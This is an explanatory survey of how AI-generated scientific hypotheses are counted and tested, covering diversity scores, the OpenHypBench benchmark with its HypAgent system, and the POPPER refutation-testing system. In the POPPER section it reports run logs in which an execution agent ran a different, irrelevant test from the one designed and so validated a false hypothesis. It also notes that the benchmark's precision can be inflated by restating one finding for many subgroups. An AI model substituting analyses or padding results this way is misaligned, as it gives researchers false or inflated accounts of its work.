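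Si and colleagues counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea on the same topic was above 0.8. About 200 of the 4,000 ideas (5%) were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell in later batches, and the running total of distinct ideas levelled off. They concluded that generating more ideas mostly produces more duplicates.

The 5% depends on the threshold, which was chosen by judgement after inspecting pairs of ideas, and on the order of the ideas. Suppose A and C are both close to B but not to each other. Only A survives if the model generates them in the order A, B, C, but both A and C survive if the order is A, C, B.

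### The effective number of hypotheses

A threshold classifies each pair of hypotheses as either the same or different. The Vendi score (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) instead uses how similar they are. It adapts the effective number of species, a measure from ecology. A forest with ten equally common species has an effective number of 10, but if nearly every tree is an oak, the number is close to 1.

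For n hypotheses, the calculation starts with a table K that gives the similarity of every pair, with 1s where a hypothesis meets itself. Dividing K by n and finding its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, gives n numbers that are never negative and add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

effective number = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Here 0 ln 0 counts as 0. The score is n if the hypotheses are all completely dissimilar and 1 if they are all identical.

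Take three hypotheses, two of them identical and the third completely different:

| | A | Copy of A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy of A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Dividing this table by 3 gives eigenvalues of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) proves that when different kinds of item are completely dissimilar, the nonzero eigenvalues are simply the share of each kind. A makes up two thirds of the set and B one third, so:

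effective number = exp(−2/3 ln 2/3 − 1/3 ln 1/3) = exp(0.637) = 1.89

The set contains two distinct hypotheses, but the score is slightly below 2 because A appears more often than B. With two copies of each, the score would be exactly 2.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, applied this score to hypotheses from 12 models made by Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. These hypotheses also came from papers. Each model read 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 on biology, and proposed a new hypothesis that went beyond each one. The team ran every model ten times on every paper and calculated the effective number for sets of ten hypotheses:

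| Source of the ten hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model, one paper | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Ten models, one paper | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Using ten models instead of one therefore added less than one effective hypothesis. The increase was small but occurred for every paper.

The experiment's design probably encouraged some of this repetition. The ten runs were independent, so a model had no access to its earlier answers when it wrote a new one. The prompt also asked for a hypothesis based on a gap or open question identified in the paper. If a paper names one obvious gap, ten human scientists might choose it too. Bisht and colleagues suspect that training models on human preferences narrows their output. Their results are consistent with that, but they didn't compare the same models before and after such training.

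The figure of "2.9 distinct hypotheses" is not a literal count, as the bottom row shows. Hypotheses about ten different papers are presumably all different, but they score only 6.5 or 7.4 out of 10 because texts from one field always have something in common.

### Counting when all the answers are known

To count repeats with certainty, researchers can use problems for which a program can list every valid answer. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, made three kinds. In one, the model learns what happens when someone disturbs individual parts of a small network, and it proposes diagrams of which part affects which. The other two ask for block structures that match a view from above, and for logical formulas that relate two parents' traits to an outcome. In each case, several answers can fit the same observations. For N proposals, the program calculates:

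validity = valid proposals / N

uniqueness = distinct proposals / N

recovery = distinct valid proposals / number of valid answers

Suppose a problem has ten valid answers and a model makes ten proposals. Nine are valid, but four of those repeat earlier ones. Validity is 90%, uniqueness is 60% and recovery is 50%.

The best models of 2025 found nearly every answer to the smaller network and block problems. On a problem with 160 valid network diagrams, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still proposed only valid ones, but just 58–72% of their proposals were distinct. On a problem with 125 valid block structures, 65–79% were distinct.

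Chen, Lin and colleagues attribute this to models producing some valid answers more often than others. Suppose there are 100 valid answers, but a model picks from the same five 95% of the time. On average, it will have found about 10 of the 100 after 100 attempts and only about 19 after 300, even though every answer it gives is valid.

But a program that picked at random 160 times from 160 equally likely answers would also repeat itself, finding only about 63% of them, which is within the range of the three models. How bad the models' results are therefore depends on whether they were given their earlier proposals. The paper calls the samples independent in one place, but elsewhere describes giving the model its history. Chance could account for much of the repetition if the models didn't have that history, but with it they could have avoided every repeat.

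Even in these problems, someone has to decide which answers count as the same. The program treats "x and y" as the same as "y and x", but it keeps "not (x and y)" separate from "(not x) or (not y)", although these two formulas give the same result for every input. They would be redundant under the standard used for the shopping baskets.

### How similar are different answers to the same prompt?

Bisht and colleagues based their experiment partly on a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, who argued that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind" because they give similar answers to open-ended prompts. In one test, 61% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method designed to increase variety. Answers to different prompts typically had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2.

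Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison is too easy, because any two sensible answers to a question will share a topic and some vocabulary. They argue that a better comparison is between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief".

They measured this in two ways, using answers from 43 of Jiang and colleagues' models. When they grouped the answers by their embeddings, pairs from different groups had a median similarity of 0.72 across 50 prompts. This method is partly circular because it uses embeddings both to form the groups and to compare them, so they also had a language model label the main idea of each answer from its text alone. Pairs with different main ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 across 15 prompts. Of the pairs with different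 ideas, 32% had a similarity above 0.8 by the first method and 20% by the second.

Part of the original finding still holds. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Models can also be very repetitive on particular prompts. In a separate set of 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% compared it to a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a small set of human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

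### What this means for thresholds and effective numbers

The objection applies to the effective numbers above, because Bisht and colleagues used the same embedding model. Ten hypotheses with a pairwise similarity of 0.72 would have an effective number of 3.1. So if different hypotheses about one paper are as similar as different answers to one chat prompt, ten entirely different hypotheses would score about 3.1, and the 2.9 for a single model would be very weak evidence of repetition.

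Results for chat answers may not hold for scientific hypotheses, and the typical similarity of different ideas ranged from 0.33 to 0.81 across prompts with the labelling method. Interpreting the 2.9 would require the same measurement for hypotheses about these papers. The comparison between one model and ten is more reliable because both sets concern the same papers.

False matches are a greater problem in a long list, because each new idea has to differ from all the earlier ones. Suppose a model generates 4,000 ideas that are all different, but any two have a 0.5% chance of a similarity above 0.8. If these chances are independent, the expected number of survivors is:

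1 + 0.995 + 0.995² + … + 0.995³⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 1 / 0.005 = 200

This is the number Si and colleagues found, and the running total would level off in the same way. The agreement doesn't show that their 4,000 ideas were all different, because real false matches aren't independent and the team looked at actual pairs before choosing the threshold. But a levelling curve alone can't show that a model has run out of ideas, and a threshold that works well on individual pairs can still discard most of a long list.

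Developers can calibrate a threshold by having people label pairs of hypotheses from the same kind of run, including low-similarity pairs, which may contain missed duplicates. They can then estimate how many different hypotheses each threshold would merge and how many duplicates it would leave. A high threshold makes sense if losing a good hypothesis is worse than reading the same one twice. No threshold will separate the pairs cleanly, though. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a pair sharing an idea had a higher similarity than a pair that didn't only about 73% of the time.

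A single diversity score can also make it hard to tell which aspect of diversity has changed. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes variety (how many groups there are), balance (how evenly items are spread across them) and disparity (how far apart the groups are). In the example with A and B, uneven balance lowered the score from 2 to 1.89. In the example with ten different hypotheses, low disparity lowered it from 10 to 3.1, although variety was as high as possible.

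Su and colleagues compared 21 measures on datasets that varied one of these properties at a time. The most widely used measure, the average distance between pairs, did worse than several others on all three properties. Graph entropy, calculated from a network built on the embeddings, did best overall. Each dataset had 10,000 items, so the ranking may not hold for a list of ten or even 500 hypotheses.

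Counting labelled ideas avoids embeddings, but the result still depends on the counting rules. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated an effective number of 6.2 for the 750 metaphors about time when they counted every comparison, and 1.9 when they left out answers that offered a list of metaphors.

### What reduces repetition, and what it costs

Neither making the output more random nor generating more proposals reliably helps. On the hardest formula problems, Chen, Lin and colleagues tried several values of temperature, a setting that controls randomness, and found no consistent improvement in recovery. When they tripled the number of proposals, recovery rose by 1.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4 but fell by 1.4 for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The falls probably reflect variation between runs, because extra proposals can't remove answers that a model has already found.

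Combining ten models raised the effective number by 24% in materials science and 19% in biology. This is a modest gain for the effort of running ten models, but a team that already has access to several loses little by dividing its attempts among them.

The evidence is mixed on whether newer models repeat themselves less. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that more recent models proposed a wider range of products for college students than older models did, though still a narrower range than people did. But Schaeffer and colleagues, who tested mostly newer models than Jiang and colleagues had, found that metaphors from the same model still had an average similarity of about 0.8.

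Changing the prompt can greatly increase the spread of embeddings without clearly producing more ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of embedding spread more than tripled, from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of labelled ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The most common idea became less dominant, but under the strongest rewordings the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to 39–45%. The team didn't check whether the answers were any good. A developer who looked only at the embeddings could mistake unusual wording for new hypotheses.

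A more direct method is to ask for the hypotheses that a model tends to miss. Models in the *HypoSpace* tests tended to give simple answers, so Chen, Lin and colleagues asked for formulas at each level of complexity in turn. Four of the seven models then found some complex formulas, when none had before. Overall recovery also improved for four models, by up to 9 percentage points. But it fell by 7.7 points for GPT-5 and 9.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they made fewer attempts at simple formulas. DeepSeek-R1's recovery fell from 25.6% to 6.4%.

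The researchers also helped the method by dividing its attempts according to the number of valid answers at each level, which they knew in advance. On a real dataset, a developer would not know these numbers and would have to guess how to divide the attempts between simple and complicated hypotheses.

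## OpenHypBench: testing systems on data with known causes

Nobody can calculate the recall of an open-ended run on real data, because there is no complete list of the true claims it should find. A table with 60 columns can support thousands of claims about thresholds, subgroups and combinations of columns, and researchers have usually published only a few of them. If a system reports a claim that isn't among those few, the published claims can't show whether it is a discovery or a mistake.

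Benchmark developers have mostly avoided this problem by asking narrower questions. OpenHypBench, which researchers at Virginia Tech and Amazon introduced in October 2026 in *Searching for What Matters*, instead uses data from an artificial world whose causes the researchers specified. They can therefore check any claim about that world, including one they didn't expect.

### Grading against fixed answers

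*DiscoveryBench* takes most of the answers to its 264 real tasks from published papers. Its developers first had to reproduce each analysis. When they started from well-known public datasets, this took up to 90 person-hours per dataset and failed about 30% of the time.

To grade a system's answer, a model judge splits both it and the reference answer into single claims, and pairs the claims that have the same context. The score runs from 0 to 100:

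score = context F1 × average over the pairs of (variable F1 × relationship accuracy)

F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high. Relationship accuracy is 100 for the right relationship, 50 for a broader one that includes it, and 0 for anything else.

One reference answer is that socioeconomic status affects college completion more for women than for men. A system that reports exactly this should score 100. If it also reports a second true finding, about people who grew up in cities, only one of its two contexts matches, so context precision is 1/2, context recall is 1, and the score falls to 67. If it reports only the second finding, nothing matches and it scores 0.

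This is reasonable for questions with a single target answer. In an open-ended test, it would penalize a system for finding something the original researchers missed. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026), which reuses these tasks, replaces context F1 with context recall. That removes the penalty for an extra finding but still gives no credit for it.

A high score doesn't guarantee a sound analysis either, because, as *PersonaScienceBench* points out, it measures only agreement with the reference answer. Meta's Llama 3 scored 11.5 without seeing the data and 11.5–13.5 in ordinary runs with it. *GenoMAS* (2025) found that many of the questions include the variables, and sometimes the direction of the relationship, so a guess that repeats the question can score well. The judging is also noisy. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the judge, compared the reference answers with themselves, they scored only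 85 out of 100. The best system scored 25 in the original tests, and *Agentics 2.0* (2026) cites a later best of 33.7.

Other benchmarks allow for more than one good answer. *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) pairs 12 datasets with research questions, such as whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Eleven experts analysed the data independently. The benchmark compares an agent's choice of variables, data preparation and statistical model with 536 decisions that the experts considered justified. It measures precision and coverage, the share of the experts' decisions that appear in at least one of ten runs. This is fairer to unusual but defensible analyses, though a sound decision still gets no credit if it isn't on the experts' list.

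In *HypoBench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) need no list for real data because they test whether hypotheses help a model make predictions, such as which of two tweets people will share more. A hypothesis can pass this test without being right about the cause. For a stricter test, they wrote their own rules, such as "Students with an A in Math will be admitted", and generated data from them. They scored each system by multiplying the share of true features it found by the accuracy of the relationships it gave for them. The best score was 93.8% on the simplest datasets, but 38.8% when the rules combined many conditions. The score measures recall, so adding wrong guesses doesn't lower it.

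Another option is to grade the evidence for each claim. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) has a model judge check each claim for controls, robustness and similar qualities, without comparing it to a target answer. Four coding agents scored 58–60 out of 100 overall, but earned only about 2 of the 15 points for control tests. This method can credit an unexpected finding, but a well-supported claim may still be false, and the benchmark cannot detect this on real data.

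### An artificial world built from real tables

OpenHypBench has 15 tasks, three each from census data, online shopping, education, finance and health. For each task, the researchers took a public dataset and kept its column names, data types and value ranges. They then replaced the relationships between the columns with ones they had specified, and generated 1 million to 10 million new rows. A system receives 53–65 columns and one yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a customer leaves or a patient returns to hospital within 30 days.

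Behind each table is a structural causal model, a set of equations that calculate each variable from its causes plus some random variation. The models contain 351 planted mechanisms in total, of seven kinds. The examples here are invented to show the differences:

| Kind of mechanism | Example | Number planted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | Customers leave more often after 47 days without a purchase | 30 |
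| Non-monotone | The youngest and oldest customers both leave more often | 47 |
| Derived feature | Leaving depends on the share of orders a customer returns | 50 |
| Interaction reversal | Discounts keep new customers but drive away old ones | 71 |
| Subgroup only | Late delivery matters only to subscribers | 57 |
| Simpson's reversal | Customers who call support leave more often overall, but less often within each price group | 47 |
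| Mediation | Late delivery causes complaints, which cause customers to leave | 49 |

The tables also contain decoys, each of which shares a cause with a variable that affects the outcome. A decoy may therefore be correlated with the outcome, but it does not affect it. Other columns are pure noise.

### Testing a claim by intervention

The paper's example of a hypothesis is that purchase recency above 47 days raises the probability of churn by six percentage points for all customers. Recency is the time since a customer's last purchase, and churn means the customer leaves.

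The evaluator tests this with an intervention. It sets recency to a chosen value for every simulated customer, whatever value the model would otherwise have produced, and recalculates everything that depends on recency. It leaves the other equations alone. It does this once with a value above 47 days and once with a value below, using 60,000 paired samples, and compares the churn rates. For example:

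effect = P(churn | do(recency = 60)) − P(churn | do(recency = 30))

"Do" means the evaluator set the value instead of selecting customers who already had it. If the claim applies only to a subgroup, the evaluator makes the comparison within that subgroup.

The difference between imposing and observing a value can be large. Suppose half the customers are bargain hunters, and 80% of them have been away for more than 47 days, compared with 20% of the others. Of those who bought something recently, 30% of bargain hunters leave, compared with 10% of the others. A long absence adds six points in both groups. The churn rates in the table are then:

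long absence: 0.8 × 36% + 0.2 × 16% = 32%

recent purchase: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%

An analysis that ignores bargain hunting finds an 18-point difference, which correctly describes the table. Intervening to change someone's recency has a six-point effect, because it doesn't change whether they are a bargain hunter. OpenHypBench requires the claimed size to be within 10% of the intervention's effect, here 5.4 to 6.6 points, so the 18-point claim counts as wrong.

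### What counts as a new mechanism

Before scoring, the evaluator removes duplicates using a fixed rule. Two hypotheses describe different mechanisms if they involve different sets of variables, have different structures (a threshold instead of a U-shape, for example) or apply under conditions that aren't equivalent. Hypotheses that differ only in wording, direction or size count as duplicates.

So "recency above 47 days raises churn by nine points" and "recency above 47 days lowers churn by six points" both incorrectly describe the same mechanism as the original. The same claim restricted to subscribers describes a new mechanism. Under this rule, the VAV1 hypothesis and its negation would share a mechanism, while the versions about immune tissue and the spleen would not. The rule is less clear about whether moving the threshold from 47 to 60 days changes the structure.

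The evaluator then calculates:

precision = distinct proposals supported by intervention / all distinct proposals

recall = planted mechanisms recovered / all planted mechanisms

Suppose a task has 24 planted mechanisms and a system makes 30 proposals, of which five are duplicates. Interventions support 10 of the remaining 25, and eight of those each match a different planted mechanism. Precision is 10/25, or 40%, and recall is 8/24, or 33%. The other two supported proposals count towards precision although they aren't among the planted mechanisms.

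The list can omit true claims even though the researchers wrote every equation. For instance, age might affect churn only by changing how often people shop, and the list might include the effect of shopping frequency but not that of age. A correct claim about age would still pass, because changing age in the model changes churn. DiscoveryBench has no comparable way to credit a correct claim that isn't listed.

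But the rule lets a system raise its precision without finding anything new. If a long absence adds six points for everyone, it also does so for women, for men and for customers in each region. These conditions aren't equivalent, so each version counts as another supported hypothesis. Recall wouldn't rise, because several matches to one planted mechanism count only once.

Keeping only the first version of each mechanism can have the opposite effect. If a system first claims nine points and later corrects this to six, its precision does not reflect the correction.

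### HypAgent and residualization

*Searching for What Matters* also introduces HypAgent, a system for this kind of search. A strong effect tends to show up in every analysis, so a system can keep rediscovering it and miss weaker ones. HypAgent tries to prevent this by subtracting what it has already explained. Each round has five steps:

1. The language model proposes six variables to investigate. It sees the column names, a random sample of rows, a summary of the unexplained part of the outcome, and the hypotheses accepted and rejected so far.
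2. A program uses 1,000 rows to estimate how much of the unexplained variation each variable accounts for. It drops any below 2% and selects the highest.
3. The model writes code to explore that variable in the full dataset, for up to ten turns, and states a hypothesis with a direction, a size and any conditions.
4. A program checks the direction and adjusts for the 12 columns most correlated with the proposed cause. It accepts the hypothesis if an effect of more than two percentage points remains.
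5. The system subtracts what all the accepted hypotheses explain, and starts again.

The search stops when none of the six proposals reaches 2%. In the reported runs, this happened after 20–36 attempts.

The subtraction in the last step is called residualization. HypAgent fits a linear regression that predicts the outcome from every variable named in an accepted hypothesis. It divides each numerical variable into five groups, so the prediction can rise and fall across that variable's range. It then subtracts the prediction from the real outcome, and the result, called the residual, becomes the target for the next round.

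With two groups in the churn example, the regression predicts 0.32 after a long absence and 0.14 after a recent purchase. A customer who left after a long absence has a residual of 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, and one who stayed has −0.32. The average residual is zero in both groups, so recency alone no longer explains anything. If the model proposes it again, it will score close to zero in step 2 unless another variable or a finer division reveals a new pattern.

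Residualization removes associations whether or not they are causal, so here it removes the whole 18-point difference, although only six points come from recency. Before the subtraction, the share of bargain hunters who leave is 23.6 points higher than the share of other customers who do. Afterwards, the average residual for bargain hunters is only 12.8 points higher, so the real effect of bargain hunting is harder to find.

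The 2% threshold may also exclude many modest effects. If half the customers have been away for a long time and 23% leave overall, a six-point difference accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in churn. The difference would have to be about 12 points to reach 2%. Recency passes in this example only because bargain hunting makes its effect look larger than it is.

Another risk is that step 4 may select a mediator, because it chooses columns by correlation. If late delivery causes complaints and complaints cause churn, adjusting for complaints can hide the effect of late delivery, and HypAgent may reject a true hypothesis.

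Even so, residualization helped. Removing it increased duplicates by 68.8% and lowered precision by 0.15 and recall by 0.12. Removing refinement, which turns a promising variable into a specific claim, lowered F1 by 0.34, compared with 0.13 for removing residualization and 0.11 for removing the selection in step 2.

### How the systems performed

The researchers compared HypAgent with eight other methods. All those that used a language model ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

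| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Minutes per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HypAgent | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 45 |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 55 |
| Language model with columns ranked by predictive value | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 13 |
| AutoDiscovery | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 41 |
| Language model without code | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 12 |
| ReAct, a simple agent that alternates reasoning and code | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 33 |
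| Subgroup analysis | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Correlation mining | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1 |
| PC, an algorithm that infers causal links | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8 |

The F1 of 0.30 in the third row looks like an error, since a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.40 give 0.27. An F1 of 0.27 would put the method level with AutoDiscovery.

HypAgent had the highest recall even when the researchers compared equal numbers of proposals, from one to 25 per task, so its lead isn't simply the result of making more proposals. But about half its distinct proposals were wrong, and it missed about half the planted mechanisms.

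Correlation mining did so badly partly because it reports only whether the outcome rises or falls with a single column. Most of the planted mechanisms involve a condition, a combination of columns or a change of direction, so even perfect results of this kind would cover few of them. The correlations it found may still be present in the data despite its low scores.

Finding the right variable was often not enough for HypAgent either. It missed 172 mechanisms:

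- 87 because it described the wrong kind of relationship
- 53 because it never found the relevant variable
- 32 because it gave the wrong size

The first and last groups make up 69% of the misses. A list of promising variables may therefore be more useful than HypAgent's recall suggests, provided someone else works out how those variables affect the outcome.

In separate tests, the researchers varied the number of rows and columns. HypAgent's F1 rose from 0.44 with 10,000 rows to 0.61 with 10 million, while most of the other methods gained nothing or got worse. HypAgent's F1 fell from 0.61 to 0.45 when the number of columns doubled from 50 to 100.

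Adding planted mechanisms made the task easier. HypAgent's F1 rose from 0.47 with five mechanisms to about 0.63 with 50, probably because almost any column is worth investigating when a 50-column table contains 50 mechanisms. The main benchmark averages 23 mechanisms per table, so precision could be much lower on a real dataset with fewer effects.

### Could a model guess the answers?

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the mechanisms in OpenHypBench. It was given the column names and the outcome but no data, and was instructed to propose effects that were plausible in the field. A related model might therefore guess some of the mechanisms from the column names alone.

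The results give some reason to suspect this. The language model that couldn't run code saw only column summaries and 1,000 rows. It still recovered a third of the mechanisms, though recovering one required an effect size within 10% of the true value. Even an exact calculation from 1,000 rows would often fail this test. With churn rates of 20% and 26% in two groups of 500, the estimated difference would be within 10% of the true one only about 18% of the time.

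Part of the result may be because larger effects are easier to estimate. But Claude Opus 4.8 was also prompted to give an expected effect size, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 may predict similar sizes. The better systems also did well on derived features, such as ratios of two columns, which are often easy to guess from column names. None of the eight comparison methods was given only the column names, so the benchmark doesn't show how well a system could score by guessing from them.

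Other benchmarks have ways to limit this. Liu and colleagues reversed their college admission rules, so that students with an F in math got in. On the more complex versions, the average discovery rate fell below 15% for the four models they tested. Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, attached mechanisms from published papers to unrelated real datasets and replaced terms that might help a model recall the source. They scored each hypothesis by whether a separate model could use it to predict the direction of changes under conditions the system hadn't seen.

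A third method is to test for shortcuts before using the tasks. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) built simulated experiments for agents and first tried simple programs on each difficulty level. A level qualified only if a program that reasoned from the evidence solved at least 75% of 64 trial problems, the best program without such reasoning solved at most 25%, and programs using particular shortcuts solved at most 35% each. OpenHypBench's developers could do something similar by giving a model only the column names and removing the mechanisms it guessed.

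### How the scoring affects the comparison

The 10% tolerance is strict for small effects. If the true effect is two points, a claim of 2.3 points fails, although the difference would rarely matter to a scientist choosing what to study next. HypAgent got only the size wrong in 32 of its misses, and counting these as recoveries would raise its recall from 51% to 60%. A more lenient tolerance could also change the gaps between methods, because it might help some more than others.

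Claude Opus 4.8 also makes the final decision on whether a supported proposal matches a planted mechanism. It may be more likely to recognize a mechanism described in words it would use itself. This could distort recall but not precision, which depends on the interventions. Liu and colleagues compared their judge with people on 100 pairs of hypotheses. The judge agreed with people 89% of the time on whether a system had found the right feature, while two people agreed with each other 92% of the time. When rating the accuracy of the relationship on a five-point scale, the judge came within one point of a person's rating 78% of the time, compared with 97% for two people. *Searching for What Matters* reports no such comparison for its own judge.

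The causal standard matters most for AutoDiscovery. Many of the surprising results it looks for are associations, so a precision of 0.21 doesn't mean that 79% of its findings misdescribed the data. The 18-point difference in churn would be a correct finding for a user who wants to predict which customers will leave, but it would count as incorrect in OpenHypBench. Searching for surprises is also a disadvantage when another model has chosen the mechanisms for their plausibility.

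HypAgent, by contrast, comes from the team that designed the benchmark. It looks for conditions that change an effect, adjusts for other variables and states an effect size, and the evaluator checks all three. These steps are useful for predicting the effect of an intervention, but because they match the evaluator's checks so closely, HypAgent's lead may be smaller on tasks designed by someone else.

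Models stronger than Claude Sonnet 4.6 were already available when these results appeared, so the scores probably understate what current systems can do. The ranking may also change, because a stronger model might refine its hypotheses well without HypAgent's fixed steps. A model's effort setting and output limit can also matter a great deal. In Lorup's tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 32 of 84 hard problems at its default effort with up to 16,384 tokens (pieces of text) per call, and 57 at its maximum effort with up to 393,216 tokens.

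## POPPER: testing one hypothesis through several attempts to refute it

OpenHypBench's evaluator can check a causal claim by changing a variable in a simulated world. Researchers with a real hypothesis, such as "ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2 (IL2)", need a laboratory to change the variable. No column in an existing dataset records whether one gene regulates another, so data can test the claim only through its measurable implications. For example, if ZAP70 has no effect on IL2, people with rare variants of ZAP70 shouldn't differ from others in immune traits that depend on IL2.

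POPPER, which Huang and colleagues developed at Stanford and Harvard, automates this indirect testing. It takes one hypothesis and a collection of datasets, then designs a test and runs it. If the evidence isn't strong enough, it designs another, up to a fixed limit. Several weak results can therefore combine to provide enough evidence, whereas AutoDiscovery evaluates each hypothesis with a single analysis.

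The difficulty is deciding when to stop testing. Suppose a system stops as soon as any test gives a p-value below 0.1. If the hypothesis is false, five independent tests have a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance of producing at least one such result. POPPER instead measures evidence with e-values, which keep this risk below a chosen level however many tests it runs.

The system is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, which here is "ZAP70 does not regulate IL2". If it succeeds, it counts the original hypothesis as validated. If it fails, its developers have instructed it to give the verdict "False" in its final summary. "Not validated" would be more accurate, because the system missed roughly four in ten true hypotheses in the experiments below.

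### How POPPER designs and runs a test

A design agent receives the hypothesis, the results of earlier tests and a description of each dataset's columns. It proposes a test with its own null hypothesis, then checks whether the data can be used to run the test, whether the test repeats an earlier one, and whether the test's null hypothesis must be true if the main null hypothesis is true.

A model judge called the relevance checker then scores the proposal from 0.1 to 1. In the published logs, proposals with a score of 0.8 went ahead and those with 0.6 did not. Finally, an execution agent writes and runs code until it has a p-value.

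For ZAP70, this process produced four tests:

| Round | Question | P-value | E-value | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the IL2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Does ZAP70's activity correlate with that of IL2-pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Do variants that alter ZAP70's activity also alter the IL2 pathway? | None | 0.5 (implied) | 1.33 (implied) |
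| 4 | Do people with rare ZAP70 variants differ in IL2-related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

### Turning p-values into e-values

An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be understood as the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If that hypothesis is true, the bet makes no profit on average, so a payout of $20 is good evidence that the hypothesis is false.

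POPPER calculates e-values from p-values:

e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is between 0 and 1

The published examples use κ = 0.5, which makes the formula e = 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.25 then gives an e-value of 1, which leaves the evidence unchanged. A p-value of 0.05 gives 2.24, and 0.01 gives 5. A p-value of 1 gives 0.5, which halves the evidence collected so far.

The formula meets the definition because a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 when the null hypothesis is true (or else tends to be larger). The average e-value is then at most:

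∫₀¹ κp^(κ−1) dp = 1

In principle, the agent could estimate an e-value directly. However, Jin (2025), one of the system's developers, says in the talk *POPPER* that the team found language models good at producing valid p-values but not e-values.

### Why the system can stop at any time

POPPER multiplies the e-values together, which is like betting its whole balance on each new test. If the null hypothesis is true and each bet is fair given everything that came before, the expected balance never rises above the original dollar. This holds for any rule for deciding when to stop, as long as the rule doesn't depend on future results.

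This limits the risk of a false positive. If a balance that is never negative had more than a 10% chance of being at least $10, its average would be above 0.1 × $10 = $1. More generally:

P(product ≥ 1/α) ≤ α

POPPER therefore validates a hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, which is 10 for a maximum error rate of 10% and 20 for 5%. Slides from VVSOR (2021), the Dutch society for statistics, give the stronger result that the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. So a researcher can stop when the product reaches 20, or when the money runs out, without invalidating the test.

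*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022) traces the underlying theory to work by Abraham Wald and others in the 1940s and 1950s, and reports that interest in tests that stay valid at any stopping time grew rapidly only from about 2017.

ZAP70's total of 30.78 passes both thresholds. Round 3 produced no result, and without a factor for that round the total would be about 61, so POPPER must have halved the evidence, as if the p-value had been 1. In the paper's description, POPPER records a failed attempt and moves on, which would suggest no factor at all. Halving is more cautious, but it makes true hypotheses harder to validate when the code often fails.

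POPPER is very conservative when its tests are independent and their p-values are valid. A single test needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less to reach the threshold of 10. Under these conditions, POPPER would wrongly validate only about 1.0% of false hypotheses if it could run three tests, and about 1.8% if it could run five. The permitted rate is 10%, which leaves a lot of room for mistakes by the agents.

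### Three assumptions and how they fail

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The run logs that Huang and colleagues published alongside their results contain violations of the first two.

The **implication** requirement is that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every test must also be true. Otherwise, correctly rejecting a test's null hypothesis might provide no evidence about the original claim.

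This happened with the gene RAB39A. The design agent proposed testing whether variants near the gene affect immune traits related to IL2. The execution agent instead looked up whether variants affect the activity of RAB39A in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. They do, with a p-value of 2.81 × 10⁻¹³, but this is irrelevant to IL2. The product rose to about one million, and POPPER validated a false hypothesis. If the assumptions had held, the chance of a false hypothesis reaching such a large product would have been at most one in a million.

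The assumption can fail even when the analysis is faithful. For the gene LCP2, the decisive test was whether the gene is more active in immune tissues than elsewhere. It is, but so are many genes that don't regulate IL2. The design agent had rejected this kind of test for that reason in the RAB39A run, but accepted it for LCP2, where it raised the product from 0.41 to 22.68. The mixture of cells in each tissue causes a similar problem for ZAP70's second test.

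The relevance checker is poorly suited to catching this. Its instructions cover the strength of the evidence, the biological mechanism and the predictive value of the result, but not whether the test's null hypothesis follows from the main one, so an invalid test can still score well. Three of the paper's authors rated 90 proposed tests using the same instructions and considered 77% strongly relevant, compared with about 85% for the checker. Their scores correlated moderately with the checker's (0.55).

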